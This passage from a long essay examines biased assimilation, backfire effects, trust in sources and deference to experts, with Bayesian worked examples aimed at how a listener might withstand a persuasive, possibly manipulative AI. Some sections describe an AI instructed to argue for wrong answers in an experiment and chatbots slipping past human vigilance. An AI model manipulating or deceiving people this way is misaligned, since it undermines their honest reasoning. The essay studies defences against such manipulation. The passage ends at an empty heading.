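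Guess and Coppock ran a replication online in 2014 with 50 supporters and 68 opponents of capital punishment. They kept the original wording but changed the dates on the invented studies. All the scales run from −8 to 8.

| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, Guess and Coppock | Opponents, Guess and Coppock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
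| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Self-reported change in support for the death penalty | +1.5 | −1.7 | +2.6 | −3.1 |
| Self-reported change in belief in deterrence | +1.4 | −1.8 | +2.8 | −3.5 |

The 1979 result replicated, with larger self-reported changes. But these 118 people were one group in a bigger experiment. Other participants read two studies that supported deterrence, two that contradicted it, or two that were inconclusive. If mixed evidence polarized people, opinions should have been more spread out among those who read one study on each side than among those who read two inconclusive ones. Guess and Coppock found no significant difference.

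### The backfire effect

Before these doubts spread, the idea of polarization had moved from psychology into political science. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reported two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge reported similar habits in 2006, added that people seek out information they expect to agree with, and concluded that political arguments push opponents further apart. Later researchers have confirmed many times that people rate arguments they agree with as stronger, but the evidence that arguments push people apart has held up much less well.

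In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler made a more alarming claim. In five experiments, undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read mock news articles in which a politician said something dubious, and some of the articles included a correction. In two of the experiments, the correction strengthened belief in the claim among the people most inclined to believe it. Conservatives who read the corrections became surer that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction and that tax cuts had raised government revenue. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect.

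The backfire effect has been very hard to replicate. Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. They chose polarized topics where they most expected backfire, but none of the corrections backfired. Poynter (2016) reported on an early version of the work, in which a correction backfired on one of 36 issues, Iraqi weapons, and a simpler wording eliminated the effect. Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, accepts that the effect is extremely rare and adds that journalists had read far too much into the original paper, which never showed that corrections usually fail.

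Some results that look like backfire concern what people want or intend to do, not what they believe. Tappin and Gadsby (2019), in *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain*, point to a French experiment in which supporters of Marine Le Pen accepted accurate figures about immigration but didn't change how they intended to vote. In some vaccine studies, too, people accepted the correction but became less willing to vaccinate. A person can fully accept a fact and still decide that it doesn't change what they should do.

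In a 2015 poll, 42% of Americans still thought that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Nyhan argues that false beliefs like this last, even if people accept corrections, because the corrections wear off and seldom reach the people who need them. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the share had fallen back to its earlier level. In the weeks before the 2016 election, among people who read an untrustworthy site's article that fact-checkers had examined, only 3% also read the fact-check.

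So a false belief can survive for years even if nobody discounts the evidence against it. A persuader who can return to the subject every day doesn't have the fact-checkers' problem.

### Moving in parallel

Guess and Coppock's paper reports three randomized experiments. The first used a national sample of 2,122 people in June 2016, about ten days after a gunman killed dozens of people at an Orlando nightclub. Some participants saw graphs from an invented article showing that states with stricter gun laws had fewer gun deaths and assaults, some saw graphs showing the reverse, and some saw no graphs. Opinions hardly moved, except that the evidence against gun control cut support for stricter laws by 7 or 8 percentage points among people who had supported them, the group one would have expected to resist that evidence.

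The second experiment used videos about the minimum wage. Compared with people who saw one video on each side, people who saw two videos in favour of a rise wanted a higher minimum wage, by about $1.40 if they had initially supported a rise and $0.60 if they had opposed it. Seeing two videos against a rise lowered the minimum wage people wanted by $1.70 among initial supporters and $0.70 among initial opponents.

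The third experiment, on the death penalty, had 686 participants by the corrected count in the paper's *Errata*. Reading two studies that found deterrence, rather than two that found the opposite, raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale among both supporters and opponents. Support for the death penalty itself moved less evenly, by 0.7 of a point among supporters and 0.2 among opponents.

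Altogether, 23 of the 24 main estimates were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 were statistically significant. Where Guess and Coppock checked again at least ten days later, the effects were smaller but still present.

*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022) argues that when people on opposite sides meet the same information, they normally move toward it by a small and similar amount, so they end up about as far apart as before. For example, an argument for immigration makes both opponents and supporters of immigration a little more favourable to it. The woman with the tap water and her neighbour differ only in their priors, so both should move toward the AI's position.

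These results are only averages, so a few people could have moved away from the evidence, as Guess and Coppock admit. Their participants read calm summaries in a survey and weren't arguing with anyone they disliked. Coppock also sets aside messages that mainly tell people which side their party is on, which other researchers have found can push the two parties in opposite directions.

### Calling a study bad and moving toward it anyway

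A perfectly rational reader would often rate a study as poor and still be persuaded by it.

Suppose that any study of the death penalty has a 50% chance of being sound. A sound study gets the right answer, and the result of an unsound one is a coin toss. A supporter who is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime and an opponent who is 20% sure both read a study that finds no deterrent effect. The supporter should now put the chance that the study is sound at only 29%, because its result surprised her, while the opponent should put it at 62%. Neither has made a mistake in judging the study's quality so differently. But both should see the result as three times as likely if the death penalty does not deter crime as if it does (a likelihood ratio of 3), so the supporter's confidence in deterrence should fall from 80% to 57% and the opponent's from 20% to 8%.

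Alan Gerber and Donald Green published a model with this feature in 1999. Tappin and Gadsby quote Gerber and Green's example of a supervisor who has reviewed an employee's work, spoken to a dozen of his colleagues, and concluded that he isn't doing a good job. Then another colleague says the employee is very capable. The supervisor has no independent reason to trust this colleague less than the others, but may sensibly suspect that the colleague is a poor judge or happened to see the employee on a good day.

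The supporter makes a mistake only if she uses her low opinion of the study to decide how much to change her belief, because she then counts her prior twice. If she calculates a new likelihood ratio from the 29%, she gets 1.8 instead of the correct 3, and ends up at 69% instead of 57%. The ratings in the 1979 experiment can't show whether anyone did this, since careful readers and discounters would both have rated the contrary study lower.

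Tappin and Gadsby make a related criticism of research on motivated reasoning, or reasoning toward the conclusion one wants. Experimenters can randomly assign what a study appears to find, but usually not what a reader wants to be true. People who want the death penalty to deter murder mostly also believe that it does, so when they give a contrary study a low rating, either the wish or the belief could be the cause. Tappin and Gadsby claim only that the famous experiments fail to show that people violate Bayes' rule, not that people follow it.

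Even when the same evidence moves two people's beliefs in opposite directions, both can be rational, as Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp argue in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014). This can happen when the meaning of the evidence depends on a further question that the two people answer differently.

Suppose a group publishes a report finding that capital punishment has no deterrent effect. The opponent, who is 30% sure of deterrence, thinks the group are ordinary researchers, who would be twice as likely to publish such a report if there were no deterrent effect. The supporter, who is 70% sure, thinks the group is a lobby that mostly issues reports when it needs to answer strong evidence on the other side, which makes the report twice as likely if deterrence is real. The opponent should drop to 18% and the supporter should rise to 82%. Both have weighed the report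 correctly given what they believe about the group, but at least one of them is wrong about the group, which they could investigate.

Dorst (2023) offers a different explanation that doesn't require disagreement about sources. It starts from ambiguous evidence, meaning evidence that leaves a person unsure how she ought to respond. Suppose she is asked whether the letters P_A_ET can be completed to make a word. If she thinks of "planet", she knows that they can. If nothing comes to mind, there may be no word or she may have missed it, so it isn't obvious how much less confident she should be that there is one. Dorst proves that a series of such searches can push a person's beliefs in a predictable direction, even though each search on its own should be expected to make her more accurate.

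Finding a flaw in a study is decisive, but failing to find one is hard to interpret. So a person who looks for flaws only in studies she disagrees with can expect to drift toward what she already believed, even if she never refuses to follow the evidence.

### Kelly on looking harder at one side

Lord, Ross and Lepper judged their students surprisingly leniently. They thought that someone who knows the truth, or has good grounds to assume it, may reasonably give more credence to studies that agree with it. If the students were at fault, they thought, it was for being too sure to begin with.

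In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, Kelly replies that this is a mild form of the dogmatism argument, and that it makes belief depend on luck. Suppose a man with no opinion consults two equally reliable authorities who disagree, starting with the one whose office is closer to his home. Each statement deserves a likelihood ratio of 10, so he should end at 50% whichever he hears first. If he cuts the ratio for contrary evidence from 10 to 2, he ends at 83% when the first authority says yes and at 17% when the first says no. He could even know that he would now believe the opposite if the other office had been closer.

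Kelly thinks that people in these experiments read the contrary study more closely than the other one, rather than dismissing it. Many of the faults they found in it were real. He illustrates the difference with Cebes, who in Plato's dialogue hears Socrates argue that the soul is immortal. If Cebes says that the argument must contain a mistake somewhere because its conclusion is false, he is being dogmatic. But if his disbelief makes him go through the argument with unusual care, and he catches Socrates using a word in two senses, he has a proper reason to reject it. It doesn't matter that he would have missed the mistake if he had liked the conclusion, because the argument would still have contained it.

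The same goes for thinking of other explanations. Suppose a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than its neighbour. A supporter attributes this to deterrence and looks no further. An opponent looks for another explanation, and if she finds a plausible one, the figures support deterrence less strongly for her than for someone who hasn't thought of it. Scientists also put most of their effort into results their theories can't explain, and Kelly sees nothing unreasonable in that.

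But a believer who closely scrutinizes only the other side's evidence will, after years, know many flaws in it and few in her own side's, partly because she never looked for those. Kelly compares her to someone who hears about a man called Leopold only from a friend who passes on the bad stories and keeps back the good ones. She can reasonably think badly of Leopold while she doesn't know the friend is doing this, but once she finds out, she has to reconsider. Similarly, anyone who knows about biased assimilation should be less confident of the beliefs it has probably strengthened.

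How much one-sided scrutiny distorts the evidence depends on the case. For example, a woman might read ten studies, five on each side, each with a likelihood ratio of 2 if it is sound. She finds fatal flaws in four of the five she dislikes, but only skims the five she likes and finds none. She seems to have five sound studies against one, or odds of 16 to 1 in her favour. But if the studies she skimmed are about as bad as the ones she examined, each side has about one sound study, and the ten together give her almost no evidence either way.

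This is awkward for anyone who adopts discounting as a policy. Most people could say they didn't know their evidence was lopsided, and Kelly thinks this excuses them. But someone who has decided in advance to discount whatever contradicts her beliefs knows which way her evidence leans and why. She ought to correct for it, and a full correction would cancel whatever effect the policy had on her beliefs.

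When Kelly wrote in 2008, the finding that mixed evidence pushes people's views further apart looked secure. He returned to the question in light of newer work in *Belief Polarization, Group Polarization, and Bias* (2022). His distinction between scrutinizing contrary evidence and discounting it doesn't depend on that finding, but it does depend on the reader being able to find the flaws in an argument. A superhuman persuader could presumably hide those flaws even from a careful reader.

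### Letting in the false evidence one likes

In several of these experiments, the researchers acted as harmless manipulators, showing people fabricated evidence to see whether it would influence them. Discounting contrary evidence would have protected the participants from half of it. The gun experiment used two versions of an invented article, almost identical except that the results were reversed. A supporter of gun control who ignored all contrary evidence would have been safe from the version in which strict laws went with more deaths, but not from the equally false version in which they went with fewer. Nyhan and Reifler's participants, and Wood and Porter's, received accurate corrections, and the same rule would have led them to reject any that contradicted their views.

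It also seems that few people can ignore contrary evidence altogether. The supporters of gun control in that experiment had firm views and a recent massacre on their minds, yet a few graphs from a made-up article changed some of their answers. A listener who counts on her stubbornness to protect her from a skilled persuader may be less stubborn than she thinks.

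## Trusting sources that agree with you: experiments and simulations

People often judge a source partly by what it says. If a stranger contradicts something you are sure of, you may become slightly less sure, but mostly you trust the stranger less. The contradiction gives you a reason to doubt the source, so this is different from refusing to listen. It's a good reason if your beliefs are mostly true, but if they aren't, you will end up distrusting the people who could have corrected you.

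### An everyday guard against deception

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have mental mechanisms that guard against being misinformed. Speakers want to influence their hearers, and a falsehood sometimes does that better than the truth. If people believed whatever they heard, listening would soon stop being worthwhile. Sperber and colleagues compare conversation to walking down a crowded street, where people can stroll without worrying about collisions only because everyone pays some attention to everyone else.

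Some psychologists think people are more gullible than this. Daniel Gilbert showed participants sentences about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When he distracted participants from the signal, they tended to remember false sentences as true. But whether a Monishna is a star has few consequences, and later experimenters who used claims with obvious consequences, such as that Patrick is a good father, did not find automatic belief.

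Part of this vigilance concerns the source. Three-year-olds already prefer informants who have been right before and who seem kind. Adults are not very good at detecting lies from a speaker's manner, and even trained people find it hard to tell when a three-year-old is lying. People also respond to signs that have little to do with accuracy. According to *Trust is a two way street*, advisers who show trust in the people they advise are more persuasive.

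To understand a claim's content, a listener has to call up some related beliefs, so she can notice with little extra effort if the claim clashes with them. How she should respond to a clash depends on how confident she is in her own belief and in the source. If a drunk tells you there is a white elephant around the corner, you ignore him. If you think Gil is in his early twenties and he says he is 29, you correct yourself. But if your friend Lucy tells you that Gil must be in his early thirties, you have to lower either your confidence in your own estimate or your trust in Lucy, and it isn't obvious which.

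The psychologist Hugo Mercier suggests that people's ability to check explicitly whether claims fit together exists largely to evaluate what others tell them. He has also collected evidence that propaganda, advertising and religious missions mostly fail because people are sceptical of new claims that conflict with their beliefs. If he is right, people normally discount contrary claims to some extent, and this has protected them fairly well.

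A good argument can still get past this ordinary guard. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, Andy doubts that Steve has a girlfriend. Barbara thinks he does, but instead of saying so she mentions that Steve has been going to New York a lot. Andy can believe her about the trips and draw the conclusion himself, without relying on her judgement. An honest friend can correct Andy this way, but a manipulator can also mislead him by choosing which of Steve's habits to mention.

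Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, proposes that chatbots may not trigger people's vigilance at all. A person who explains a difficult subject fluently has usually studied it, but a language model is just as fluent when it is wrong. It is also endlessly helpful and has no visible motive. Maynard presents this as a hypothesis and acknowledges that people might learn to discount these signs, as they learned to discount advertising. Until they do, a listener who can't judge the source's reliability has to rely more on whether its claims fit her existing beliefs.

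### How much weight people give advice

*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) measured how far people move toward someone who disagrees with them. Thirty students guessed the dates of 15 historical events. They then saw another student's guess for each and could revise their own, with a small bonus for accuracy. Suppose a student guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and then sees the other student's guess of 1830. The weight she gives this advice is 0 if she stays at 1905 and 1 if she switches to 1830.

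The average weight on advice was 0.27, which would move her to 1885. Averaging the two guesses would have put her within two years of the right answer, 1869. Over all the questions, the best weight averaged 0.44. The advisers were about as accurate as the people they advised, so people had no general reason to favour their own guesses. *Seeking advice* describes this underweighting as the most consistent finding in research on how people use advice.

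In a second experiment, the better-informed half of the participants discounted advice more when it was further from their own view, giving nearby advice a weight of 0.33 and distant advice 0.17. The less-informed half gave advice about half the weight regardless of distance.

With a single adviser, the students lost little accuracy by giving advice too little weight. Taking some advice cut their average error from 56 years to 45. Yaniv calculated that adding 0.17 to every weight, to make up the average shortfall, would have cut the error by only another 3 to 6%, which was not statistically significant.

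Discounting other people's opinions reduces your accuracy more when several people disagree with you. Yaniv (2012) calls the loss of accuracy from discounting "considerable", and reports that people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. Suppose a woman has eight advisers, each as accurate as she is, whose mistakes are unrelated to one another's and to hers. She should give her own estimate one ninth of the weight. If she gives the eight advisers 27% between them, her typical error will be about 2.2 times as large as it needs to be. If she has one adviser and gives that adviser 27%, her typical error will be only about 10% larger than it needs to be.

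Yaniv also tested misleading advice in a third experiment, where a computer generated guesses at fixed distances from each participant's own, half toward the truth and half away from it. Better-informed people gave the most distant advice a weight of 0.27 when it was helpful and 0.18 when it was misleading. They filtered out some of the bad advice but also rejected most of the good. Less-informed people gave it a weight of 0.29 when it was helpful and 0.34 when it was misleading, so they didn't filter it usefully.

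According to Yaniv, people favour their own opinion because they know the reasons for it but not the reasons for the adviser's. *Decision-making for a social world* adds the evolutionary explanation that your own mind works for your benefit, while other people may not. Both are reasons to favour your own view in general, but neither explains why distant advice should get even less weight. If your own guess is any good, though, an adviser whose guess is 75 years from yours is more likely to be a poor guesser than one whose guess is 15 years away.

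### Doubting the claim and the source together

When a source contradicts you, how much should you lower your trust in it, and how much should you lower your confidence in your own belief? Suppose a woman is 90% sure of a claim and thinks a source has a 50% chance of being reliable. A reliable source is right 90% of the time, and an unreliable one is right half the time. The source tells her the claim is false. The claim may be true or false, and the source may be reliable or unreliable, which gives four possibilities. She should multiply the probability of each by the chance that it would produce a contrary report.

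| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of a contrary report | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim true, source reliable | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.045 |
| Claim true, source unreliable | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| Claim false, source reliable | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| Claim false, source unreliable | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

The products add up to 0.34. The two rows in which the claim is true make up 0.27 of that, so her belief falls to 79%. The two in which the source is reliable make up 0.09, so her trust falls from 50% to 26%. Her trust in the source falls more than her belief in the claim, which is a fair response to the evidence.

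If the source had agreed with her, her trust would have risen only to 62%. So one disagreement lowers her trust in a source about twice as much as one agreement raises it. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. The calculation suggests that careful reasoners could produce a similar pattern.

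Now suppose the source contradicts her twice more, each time based on a new test with its own independent chance of error. If she reasons exactly, her belief falls to 57%, but her trust rises again, to 37%, because an unreliable source, whose reports are like coin flips, would seldom give the same answer three times in a row. To get this right, she has to remember that her distrust depended on whether the claim was true. After the first report, she should have thought that the source was probably unreliable if the claim was true (83%), but probably reliable if it was false (64%).

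Most people wouldn't keep track of that. Suppose she remembers only two numbers, 79% for the claim and 26% for the source, and treats them as unrelated when the next report comes in. After three reports, she is still 66% sure of the claim, and her trust in the source has fallen to 11%.

| Contrary reports | Exact: belief | Exact: trust | Separate numbers: belief | Separate numbers: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
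| 0 | 90% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| 1 | 79% | 26% | 79% | 26% |
| 3 | 57% | 37% | 66% | 11% |
| 10 | 2% | 97% | 47% | 5% |

The difference is large by the tenth report. The woman with separate numbers has used Bayes' rule every time and need not want to keep her belief, but she mistakenly counts her prior twice, once directly and once through her distrust of the source.

### Confirmation bias from a poor memory

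*Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning* (Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues, 2024) bases a model of human belief on this mistake. Pilgrim and colleagues argue that people can hardly avoid it. Someone who tracked how 300 yes-or-no beliefs depend on one another would have to store about 10^90 probabilities, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If she treated the beliefs as unrelated, she would need only 600.

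The simulated people start out 80% sure of a claim and 50% sure that a source is reliable, where a reliable source is right 75% of the time. They trust sources that agree with them more than sources that disagree, and hold their belief more firmly than an exact reasoner would. If they can hear only one source and want to learn as much as possible, they strongly prefer the one that agrees, because they expect little information from a source they don't trust.

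The order in which people hear reports also matters. Suppose, with the numbers from the worked example, that a man with no opinion hears one source say yes three times and then another say no three times. An exact reasoner would end at 50% and trust the two sources equally. A man who tracks his belief and his trust in each source separately ends up 78% sure that the answer is yes, with 67% trust in the first source and 6% in the second. If half a town hears the sources in one order and half in the other, the town splits into two camps, though everyone has heard the same six reports. Kelly objected to this dependence on luck in people who discount on purpose, but here it arises without anyone deciding to discount. Ulrike Hahn, Christoph Merdes and Momme von Sydow showed in 2018 that people who track beliefs and reliability separately end up with different beliefs depending on the order of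 the evidence.

The model also produces polarization. If a supporter who is 80% sure and an opponent who is 20% sure hear those six reports in the same order, they end at 97% and 13%. This can happen even when both start with the same views about the sources, whereas perfectly rational people in a setting like this would diverge only if those starting views differed.

Pilgrim and colleagues count this as a success and cite the 1979 capital punishment experiment as an example. But later researchers seldom found such polarization when they measured opinions before and after, so either people remember more than the model assumes, or the effect requires longer exposure to a source than a survey allows. The ratings of study quality in the 1979 experiment fit the model better than the claims about changed opinions do.

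Pilgrim and colleagues don't claim that their simple model describes exactly how people reason, and the experimental support for it is indirect. In one study they discuss, people compared two restaurants, each with one outstanding attribute. When they read the attributes one at a time, they tended to prefer the restaurant whose strong point came early, but this preference disappeared when they saw everything on one page. That would be expected if the bias comes from updating step by step, but the study didn't measure trust in a source.

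The model's listeners would be slow to accept a true correction, but they would also resist some manipulators. If a persuader says ten times that the claim is false, whether or not it is, the exact reasoner in the table falls to 2%. She has considered only honest experts and coin flips, so the persuader's consistency convinces her. The woman with separate numbers is still at 47%. Her poor memory partly protects her, but she would have resisted an honest expert just as much.

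The exact reasoner can do better by considering that she might be hearing from a persuader. Suppose she had given this a 10% chance at the start and split the rest evenly between an expert and a coin. After ten contrary reports, she would still be 78% sure of the claim, and 86% sure that the source was a persuader. The suspicion she had before the first report would protect her, and she would need an independent reason to set it at 10% rather than 1%.

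### Trapped priors and protective excuses

A trapped prior is a belief that distorts how a person sees new evidence so much that nothing they are likely to encounter will dislodge it. For example, a man who is terrified of dogs may feel that a friendly dog running up to him is attacking, in which case the harmless encounter leaves him more afraid than before.

The worked example becomes a trap of this kind if the unreliable source is a liar who is wrong 90% of the time instead of 50%. An exact reasoner who is 90% sure of the claim stays at 90% however often the source contradicts her, because an honest source denying a false claim would give the same answers as a liar denying a true one. But if she stores separate numbers, she goes from 90% to 97% after two contradictions and 99% after three, because she has decided that the source is a liar and now counts each denial as evidence for the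 claim.

Something like this happened in a simulated presidential primary that David Redlawsk ran in 2002. Participants who judged the candidates as they went along liked their favourite more after reading something bad about him. Redlawsk told others that he would test them on what they had read and ask them to justify their choice. They liked their favourite less after bad news. Pilgrim and colleagues reproduce this result by assuming that unreliable sources are wrong more often than right. Redlawsk thought that the second group tried harder to be accurate. Either explanation suggests going back over all the evidence together, including whatever first made you distrust the source.

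Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, describes a more general way in which beliefs survive contrary evidence. A central belief usually meets the evidence with the help of auxiliary hypotheses, which are side assumptions such as "this telescope works" or "this witness is honest". When the evidence contradicts the combination, one can blame either. Suppose the evidence rules out a central belief *h* and an auxiliary *a* both being true, and was certain to appear otherwise. Then

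P(*h* | evidence) = P(*h*) × [1 − P(*a* | *h*)] / [1 − P(*a* | *h*) × P(*h*)].

Someone who is 90% sure of *h* drops only to 82% if she thought the auxiliary assumption 50% likely, but to 47% if she thought it 90% likely. So how well a strong belief survives contrary evidence depends on whether that evidence can be attributed to an error in a less certain assumption.

Blaming an auxiliary assumption instead of the theory can be good science. When Uranus departed from the orbit Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams proposed that an unseen planet was responsible, and a year later astronomers found Neptune. Le Verrier then explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing it, and Le Verrier died believing in it, but it doesn't exist. Astronomers could explain the oddity only after Einstein replaced Newton's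 theory. Le Verrier reasoned in much the same way both times, and it took further observation to show which explanation was right.

Manipulators can also exploit distrust of sources. Gershman notes that the tobacco industry worked to undermine faith in smoking research as a whole. Anyone it convinced would give less weight to the next study before reading it. A listener who relies on distrust to protect her therefore has to ask where that distrust came from, since the persuader may have planted it.

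Gershman leaves open whether people really reason this way, because motivated reasoning could explain many of the same cases. But in one experiment he helped run, people discounted bad news more when they had independent grounds for thinking it might be fake. Participants chose between two mines, hoping for gold. Some knew that a bandit sometimes swapped the contents for rocks, and others knew that a tycoon sometimes swapped them for gold, but nobody knew when. Participants learned less from finding rocks with the bandit than with the tycoon. They still leaned toward good news overall.

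### When agreement is a fair test

A listener can use agreement to judge a source if her own beliefs are mostly accurate and the source formed its views independently of her. Suppose she gets 90% of yes-or-no questions on a subject right, and a source's mistakes are unrelated to hers. A reliable source, also right 90% of the time, will agree with her on 82% of the questions, while a source that guesses at random will agree on 50%. After a few dozen questions she can probably tell them apart.

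If she is right only half the time, the reliable source and the coin will each agree with her on half the questions, so she can't use agreement to tell them apart. If she is right only 30% of the time, perhaps because she learned the subject from a bad book, the reliable source will agree with her 34% of the time and the coin still 50%, so she will trust the coin more. She would do better to trust whoever disagrees with her, but she could only know that if she knew how often she was wrong.

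The test also fails if the source's views aren't independent of the listener's. Two people who learned from the same bad book will agree about its mistakes. In the divided town, neighbours in the same camp will find one another reliable because they all believed the same source. And a persuader who repeats the listener's opinions back to her will agree every time, so ten agreements in a row are about seven times as likely from a flatterer as from a reliable source.

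It is safer to test a source on questions whose answers don't depend on the belief in dispute. In the 1920s, Ernest Rutherford and a physicist named Pettersson ran similar experiments in which assistants watched a screen for flashes caused by charged particles. Only Pettersson's assistants saw flashes. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick then tested them under conditions in which no particles could have been emitted, and they reported just as many flashes. The test gave Rutherford a reason to distrust their reports other than their disagreement with his own team.

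A listener can test an AI in a similar way, by asking it questions whose answers she can check. This should expose an incompetent source, but it works less well against a manipulator, who can answer the test questions honestly and lie about the one that matters. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom you can generally trust about Japanese prints, but less when she is selling one.

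## Rival ancient histories: when a convincing argument proves nothing

A reader of a stranger's book has no track record to go on, so she has to judge the argument itself. This works only if she can tell a good argument from a bad one, and on some subjects most people can't. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander found that he couldn't when he read rival accounts of ancient history, and he made it a policy to ignore certain arguments even when he can't answer them.

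In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander (2019) recalls reading pseudohistory when he was young. One of the best examples was Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which shifts Egyptian history by several centuries to match the Bible. Alexander found it so obviously right that he hardly bothered to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, they seemed so devastating that he couldn't believe he had fallen for the book. Then he read the replies to the rebuttals and felt silly for having doubted Velikovsky. He went back and forth like this for several more rounds.

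Reading other crackpots got him out. Some were almost as gifted as Velikovsky, and all of them seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but they contradicted one another. They variously explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilization, or giant waves from a meteor strike. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He didn't want to spend thirty years studying the Near East, so he decided to believe the archaeology professors. If someone now gives him a good argument that the Early Bronze Age was nothing like what historians think, he will say that it makes complete sense and refuse to change his mind. He calls this epistemic learned helplessness, after the psychologists' term for giving up on something because trying has never worked.

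He could find this out without knowing which theory was right. If four incompatible theories all seem practically proven, at least three of them seem that way despite being false. He couldn't have learned that from one convincing book or from a long argument between Velikovsky and his critics.

### What the source would have said anyway

Alexander defends his policy by arguing that if false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, then convincingness is no evidence either way, and he should stick with his prior. This is correct in terms of likelihood ratios, because the ratio is then 1.

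But that likelihood also depends on how the source decides what to argue for. If a historian defends only what years of research have led her to believe, the fact that she is making an argument is some evidence for its conclusion, even if Alexander can't judge the argument at all. He gets no such evidence from a persuader who would defend anything.

Suppose a woman is 95% sure of something, and a source gives her a convincing argument against it. An honest source would produce such an argument 80% of the time if she is wrong and 8% of the time if she is right. A manipulator would produce one 80% of the time either way. If *m* is the chance that the source is a manipulator, the likelihood ratio is

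0.8 / (0.8*m* + 0.08(1 − *m*)) = 10 / (1 + 9*m*).

The last column of the table shows what happens if the source argues *for* her belief instead, with the same percentages reversed.

| Chance the source is a manipulator | Likelihood ratio | Belief after an argument against it | Belief after an argument for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 66% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 5.3 | 78% | 99.0% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 91% | 97.2% |
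| 100% | 1 | 95% | 95% |

Even a 10% chance that the source is a manipulator cuts the ratio almost in half, because manipulators attack true beliefs ten times as often as honest sources do. After hearing the argument against her belief, she should think there is a 43% chance that it came from a manipulator.

She should also apply the same cut to arguments that support her view. If she is sure the source is a manipulator, she should stay at 95% whichever side it takes. If she applies the cut only to arguments that contradict her view, she is discounting. Hearing one argument on each side, both from sources with a 50% chance of being manipulators, would leave her 99% sure, when the two should cancel out and leave her at 95%.

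Sources whose arguments don't depend on the truth are easy to find. In *The Dark Arts*, a debater describes improvising a story about how giving Russia the Arctic would lead to a nuclear first strike. The story was ridiculous but coherent, and an opponent who had never studied Russian nuclear doctrine or hypersonic missiles couldn't rebut it. Listeners who knew the debater had improvised the story should have given it no weight, even if they already thought Russia shouldn't have the Arctic.

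The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel proposes a rule of this kind for his own profession. In a post quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), he says journals should reject papers written by AI. He thinks a paper by a human expert is better evidence that its view is worth thinking about than a paper by a language model. Journals that follow the rule will reject some good arguments unread. But the rule applies equally to papers that defend Schwitzgebel's own views, so it doesn't protect his priors as discounting would.

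### Who can tell a good argument from a bad one

Alexander's gullibility about the Bronze Age may be fairly typical of people on unfamiliar subjects. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability. Students in a trial run got 47% right, slightly worse than chance. In the experiments, participants answered all 30 and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an AI, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for, whether or not that answer was right.

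Arguing for the truth gave the AI little advantage, and only with participants who had been very confident of their original answer. For everyone else, finding the AI persuasive was almost no evidence that it was right. Alexander assumes the same is true of himself.

Participants did learn how far to trust the AI when the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation. They then followed a consistently right AI 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. When the researchers didn't reveal the answers, the consistently wrong AI persuaded people 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%. So participants could estimate something like *m* from the AI's results, but not from listening to it. But Jones and colleagues chose questions that people find confusing, and listeners may do better on subjects they know.

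Experts are presumably much better at telling good arguments from bad ones. An archaeologist who reads *Ages in Chaos* can check its claims against inscriptions and pottery. If good arguments convince her 80% of the time and bad ones 5% of the time, then being convinced should multiply her odds that an argument is good by 16. This is an objection to everyone adopting learned helplessness, because Alexander can safely defer to the professors only if they judge arguments on their merits. He agrees, and thinks that people who never develop this helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but are also the only ones who can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

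A persuader can also exploit deference to experts. In a later post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander still advises people to trust experts over their own judgement, but he warns that this advice leads everyone to pose as an expert. He cites a *New York Times* article that implied most economists opposed school vouchers by reporting that only 36% supported them. In fact, only 19% opposed them, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer.

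Ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that some people promoted as a treatment for Covid, is a harder case. Its supporters could cite impressive studies and a specialist who had written a respected textbook. Most doctors and epidemiologists suspected that the drug worked until those studies turned out to be flawed or fraudulent. Someone who trusted the experts early on would have shared their mistake, but she would have learned of the correction if she kept listening to them.

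A layperson can look up a survey of economists much more easily than she can assess the economics of vouchers. A persuader who knows she defers to experts will probably quote them to her, but she can at least check whether the quotations are fair.

### Beliefs that sound weird

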